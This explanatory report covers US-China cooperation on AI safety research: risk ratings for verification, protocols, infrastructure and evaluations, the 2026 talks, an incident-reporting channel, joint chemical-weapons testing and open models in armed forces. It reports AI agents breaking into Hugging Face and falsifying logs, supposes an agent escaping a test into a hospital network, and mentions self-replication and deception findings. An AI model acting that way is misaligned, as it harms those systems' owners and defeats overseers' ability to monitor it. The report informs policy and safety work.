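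Bucknall and colleagues examined what could go wrong if rivals cooperated in each of four areas of this research. They use "cooperation" to mean either coordination or collaboration. In coordination, countries agree on a goal and pursue it separately, as 27 countries and the EU did in a statement at Seoul in 2024. In collaboration, they work jointly, as the American and British testing institutes did when they tested OpenAI's o1 model. Collaboration usually carries more risk because people may have to share computers, data or models.

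### Who already works together

American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other pair of countries. In 2017 China overtook the UK as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, and it kept that place in the following years. However, Americans write most of their safety papers without foreign co-authors.

The figures come from a public database of research activity and have several limits. Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so the series ends around the time the United States first imposed broad controls on chip exports to China and OpenAI released ChatGPT. A paper with co-authors in several countries counts once for each country. If Americans wrote eight papers with Chinese colleagues only, four with British colleagues only and two with both, the database would record 16 instances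 of co-authorship for 14 papers. The counts don't show what the partners learned from each other, or whether a Chinese co-author lived in the United States for most of the project and moved home before publication.

Companies have cooperated too, sometimes with large effects on what AI can do. Microsoft set up a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced residual networks. In these networks, a group of layers computes a correction *F*(*x*) to its input *x* and passes on *x* + *F*(*x*), which makes very deep networks much easier to train. Developers around the world adopted the idea. This was capability research, but it shows how quickly a method published in one country spreads to others.

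### Four risks

Bucknall and colleagues list four ways in which cooperation on safety could harm a country that takes part:

- It could advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, for example through capability externalities.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the country itself, especially if that country has the lead.
- It could expose secrets about something other than AI. To estimate what an AI attack would do to a power grid, researchers need to know the grid's weak points.
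- It could let the rival do deliberate harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

The first two are easy to confuse. If a joint project makes every country's models 10 per cent better at planning, the leader keeps its lead, but its rivals have the improvement too. If a rival learns a technique from the project that the leader already knew, the leader gains nothing and the rival catches up a little.

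### Four areas of research

| Area | General capabilities | Rival's capabilities | Other secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

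These ratings from Bucknall and colleagues are judgements, not measurements, and none of them is higher than moderate.

**Verification** means checking an existing claim about an AI system or the computers behind it. Confirming that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset is verification, while asking what data the developer used is an evaluation. The checker needs to learn only whether the claim is true, so the two sides can agree beforehand on what each will reveal. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries fly over each other's territory with cameras of a fixed resolution.

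Suppose two countries agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. An inspector finds 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and confirms that they ran for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. The chips can have done at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, so the inspector knows the developer kept to the limit on that site without learning anything about the model's design. But an inspector who walks through a data centre may also see its security systems, and a country that helps write the checking software could hide a flaw that lets it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws. Many verification methods are still immature, especially those for proving that a complex AI system will behave as specified.

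**Protocols** are written procedures, such as a standard for protecting a model's weights from theft or a company's rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. They look safest to share because they mostly record what both sides already know. This is also their main weakness, since a country learns little from them, though it may gain a commitment or a shared definition. Countries also use standards to favour their own companies, although the paper describes Chinese misuse of the process as the exception.

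**Infrastructure** covers shared computers and software for safety research. A computing cluster is general-purpose, so a partner could use it to build a weapon, but this would probably leave traces that the others could see. Software for running tests is easier to share. Testing institutes from several countries have used British and Singaporean test software in a joint exercise.

**Evaluations** are harder to share than they look because evaluators have to get a model to perform at its best, and the methods for doing so are useful to any developer. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A rival can also use a good test of a dangerous ability to measure its own progress towards it. Tests for false or biased answers raise fewer problems, and each country needs the other's native speakers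 for tests in several languages.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas, but they do not say that countries should avoid the other two. They also did not study the benefits of cooperation in each area. A joint test that prevents a serious accident could well justify a moderate risk, and a protocol with very little risk may have almost no benefit.

### The government talks of 2026

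The two governments first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little more happened until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to start a regular dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that they wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

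China and the United States held a first exchange on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to China's Commerce Ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington in late September, the two presidents then set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's short announcement, which does not define "incident". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both the dialogue and the channel.

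The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", a subject much closer to research. The American government would then be telling China about testing methods while withholding its own testing framework from the American public.

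Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi said more generally that AI should remain "under human control", according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Press accounts of the meeting do not mention any exchange of testing methods.

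### A common standard for reporting incidents

The incident channel needs the kind of protocol that Bucknall and colleagues favour. Before the two governments can use the channel, they have to decide what counts as an incident, how serious it must be to be reported, and what the report should contain.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggested that one trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had recently broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and falsified logs to hide their activity. Triolo pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

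Suppose that an American company's agent escapes from a test and gets into a hospital network in Shanghai. A report might have these entries:

| Entry | Who should get it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the break-in and the addresses the agent used | Chinese officials, at once | They need it to find the agent |
| What the agent has changed or damaged | Chinese officials, at once | Doctors may be relying on false records |
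| Whether the company has stopped the agent | Chinese officials, at once | It affects whether to disconnect the hospital |
| The software flaw the agent used | The hospital and the software's maker first | Others could use it before a repair |
| The model's design and training | Nobody in China | It does not help to stop the agent |

The standard would not make any model more capable. China would learn from a report that an American model can escape from a test, which may encourage competitors, but the report would not include instructions for building such a model. A report could expose other secrets, because a weak point in one hospital may also exist in an American hospital or a military clinic. Triolo thought the channel would last only if the two sides could protect sensitive information.

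The "minimal" rating for protocols understates the last risk, deliberate harm. A government could attack a network on purpose and report an accident. Suppose Chinese officials think that 10 of every 100 attacks by American agents are accidents. The United States reports 9 of those 10, and falsely reports 9 of the 90 deliberate attacks as accidents. Half of the reports are then true, so a reported attack has a 50 per cent chance of being an accident, up from 10 per cent without a report. If the United States lied about 45 of the 90, only 9 of 54 reports would be true, and the chance would be about 17 per cent.

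A report would be more believable with records that the other side could check. These records would have to come from a system the agent cannot alter, given what the agents at Hugging Face did to their logs. The two governments could open the incident channel without research on verification, but that research would make the channel more useful.

### A joint test for help with chemical weapons

The United States and China could plausibly cooperate to keep dangerous weapons knowledge from terrorists. Both have belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent mentioned the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as a possible topic for the talks. But a joint test of whether models help with chemical weapons is one of the harder things to share.

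In the fullest version of joint testing, chemists from both countries would pool their test questions and answers and put the questions to each other's models with the safeguards switched off. The test could help Chinese developers, even though it would not directly improve the models, because they would see how American evaluators get the most out of a model and would have a score to aim for. An expert who read 200 of the questions would learn which poisons and methods the other government worries about, and perhaps what its chemists know. The visiting team could also look for a way to steal or sabotage the model during the test.

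A smaller version would avoid most of these problems. Each country would write its own questions, test its own models, and share only the method and the totals. It might report that a model answered 120 of 200 questions correctly with the safeguards off, and 4 with them on. The other country would learn that the safeguards block most of the correct answers, without seeing the questions. But it would have to trust the result, and the two countries' scores would not be comparable if one had written easier questions.

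Bucknall and colleagues mention secure testing environments as a way to keep test data private. One country could load its encrypted questions into a protected part of a computer, and the other could load its model. The computer would then run the test and release only the score. This works only if both sides trust the hardware. If an American company designed the chips, Chinese officials might suspect a backdoor, just as Pakistan suspected that American locks would contain an off switch.

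The two governments could start by agreeing on how to run and score a test, using questions about harmless chemistry that requires skills similar to those in their secret questions. Each could then apply the method to its secret questions at home. This would fit Bessent's phrase about exchanging "best practices", and neither government would have to hand over a model.

### Open models in armed forces

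Armed forces can already use openly released AI, whatever governments agree. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters that six Chinese researchers had built a military tool called ChatBIT on one of Meta's Llama models. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's armed forces. The tool was meant to help process intelligence and support operational decisions.

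According to The Decoder, the researchers trained ChatBIT on 100,000 records of military conversations. Even if each record had 500 words, the total would be 50 million words, whereas Meta trained the original model on at least a trillion fragments of words. Meta therefore did nearly all of the training. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called the project unauthorised but could not take the weights back. The researchers did not say whether anybody had put ChatBIT into service, so their paper is evidence only of an attempt to build a military system.

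A few days after the report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. In 2025 Reuters found that Chinese military purchasing notices and research referred to open models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. China's armed forces no longer have to depend on American models, so new American restrictions would deny them less than the same restrictions would have in 2024.

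None of this shows that safety papers strengthen armies. A model's weights are a nearly finished product, while a paper on why models hide their mistakes contains nothing a soldier can run. The clearest exception is research on fooling image classifiers. In 2022 a group that included researchers at the Academy of Military Science openly published a method for painting a vehicle so that object detectors miss it from many angles. The group built on years of public research on such attacks, much of it published by others to make vision systems more robust. It tested the method on cars in a driving simulator, so the paper is not evidence that an army uses the method either.

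Use of safety papers is also harder to detect than use of model weights. A team that starts from Llama usually says so, but a team that learns from a published training method may cite many papers or none, and its best work may be secret. Researchers could count how often authors at military institutions cite safety papers, then read a sample of the citing papers to see which safety research they build on. This would miss secret projects, but it would show whether the published military work draws mainly on methods such as learning from human feedback or also on studies of how models fail.

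### Secrecy and publication in China

China revised its law on state secrets in 2024. The law has three levels of secrecy and covers subjects including defence, diplomacy, science and technology, and economic development. The revision added rules for "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if disclosed. They resemble controlled unclassified information in the United States. The revised law also requires agencies to guard against secrets emerging from combined data. The Pentagon used the same reasoning when it closed its archive of test reports.

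Officials have wide discretion under this law, and China has no close equivalent of Directive 189 to assure university scientists that their unclassified results will stay unrestricted. A researcher who finds a dangerous fault in a ministry's AI system may not know whether the fault is a work secret, and has good reason to stay silent. This could limit what China reports through the incident channel. But under the law, officials should also limit secrets to what is necessary and reasonable, and publish what other laws require.

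American officials worry about China's policy of military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in the 2010s. It encourages companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology with one another. Several leading universities have long done defence research, and an American who works with a Chinese civilian laboratory may struggle to tell who else will benefit. However, the policy is partly an attempt to fix weak links between civilian and military research, so it does not prove that those links are strong. The United States has similar aims when DARPA funds universities and the Pentagon buys commercial AI.

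China's policy of military-civil fusion matters much less for published papers, which the Chinese military can read anyway, than for joint projects, where a Chinese partner might pass the military the "know-how" that worried the Corson panel.

Chinese institutions also publish safety research that Americans can use. In 2023 researchers at Peking University released *Safe RLHF*, a variant of learning from human feedback, with its code and data. The usual method asks people which of two answers is better, which mixes up two questions, since the more useful answer may also be the more harmful one. The Peking team had people judge usefulness and harm separately, and trained one model to predict a reward *R* for usefulness and another to predict a cost *C* for harm. The language model then learns to maximise

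*R* − *λC*

where *λ* rises automatically when the average harm exceeds a set limit and falls when it does not. Suppose one answer has *R* = 8 and *C* = 3, and a more cautious one has *R* = 5 and *C* = −1. When *λ* is 0.5, the first answer wins by 6.5 to 5.5. When *λ* is 1, the second wins by 6 to 5.

Chinese researchers have also published findings about the dangers of AI. A team at Fudan University reported in 2024 that two openly available models could copy themselves to run as separate programs. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of leading models for risks including cyberattacks and deception. In late 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by a state-run research institute. The publications show that Chinese researchers build on foreign safety work and let foreigners build on theirs, but they don't show how carefully the companies test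 their own products.

### A stronger rival or a safer one

Bessent said in June that the biggest AI risk for the United States was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In November he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). On this view, sharing a safety method that makes Chinese models more reliable harms the United States, even if the method helps Chinese AI only a little.

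Some accidents in China could harm Americans too, which is a common argument for sharing safety research, but others could not. The earlier model of publication assumed that a state values its rival's safety as much as its own, and that the rival uses everything it reads. To relax both assumptions, let *v* be the value that the state puts on its rival's safety, as a share of the value it puts on its own, and let *u* be the chance that the rival adopts the safety result. If the state publishes, it gains *uvs* from the rival's greater safety and gives up a military lead worth *wm*, so it should publish when *uvs* > *wm*.

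For a result with *s* = 3, *m* = 0.5 and *w* = 2, the lead is worth 1. If the result stops AI agents from breaking into computers, *v* might be 0.8, because the harm it prevents can easily cross borders. With *u* also at 0.8, publishing gains about 1.9, which is more than the lead is worth. If the result instead helps driverless cars see in fog, nearly all the harm it prevents in China would have stayed there. A state that cares only about its own citizens might then set *v* at 0.1, and publishing would gain it only 0.24, less than the lead is worth. A researcher who cares equally about Chinese drivers would set *v* at 1 and publish.

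The chance that safety research will be adopted matters as much as the danger. If commercial pressure leads Chinese companies to ignore American safety papers, publishing them gives Americans little protection. *Safe RLHF* and the later Chinese tests suggest that researchers use this work, but the evidence is weaker for companies and weakest for the armed forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI mainly to make faster decisions than its adversaries. An army with that aim may adopt methods that make its systems more accurate but skip those that make them wait for a human.

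The objection to sharing is therefore weak for findings about how agents escape from tests, deceive their operators or damage other people's computers. Some of these findings could help an attacker, but they have less military value than methods that make AI work better in many settings. The accidents they might prevent would also be among the most likely to reach the United States.
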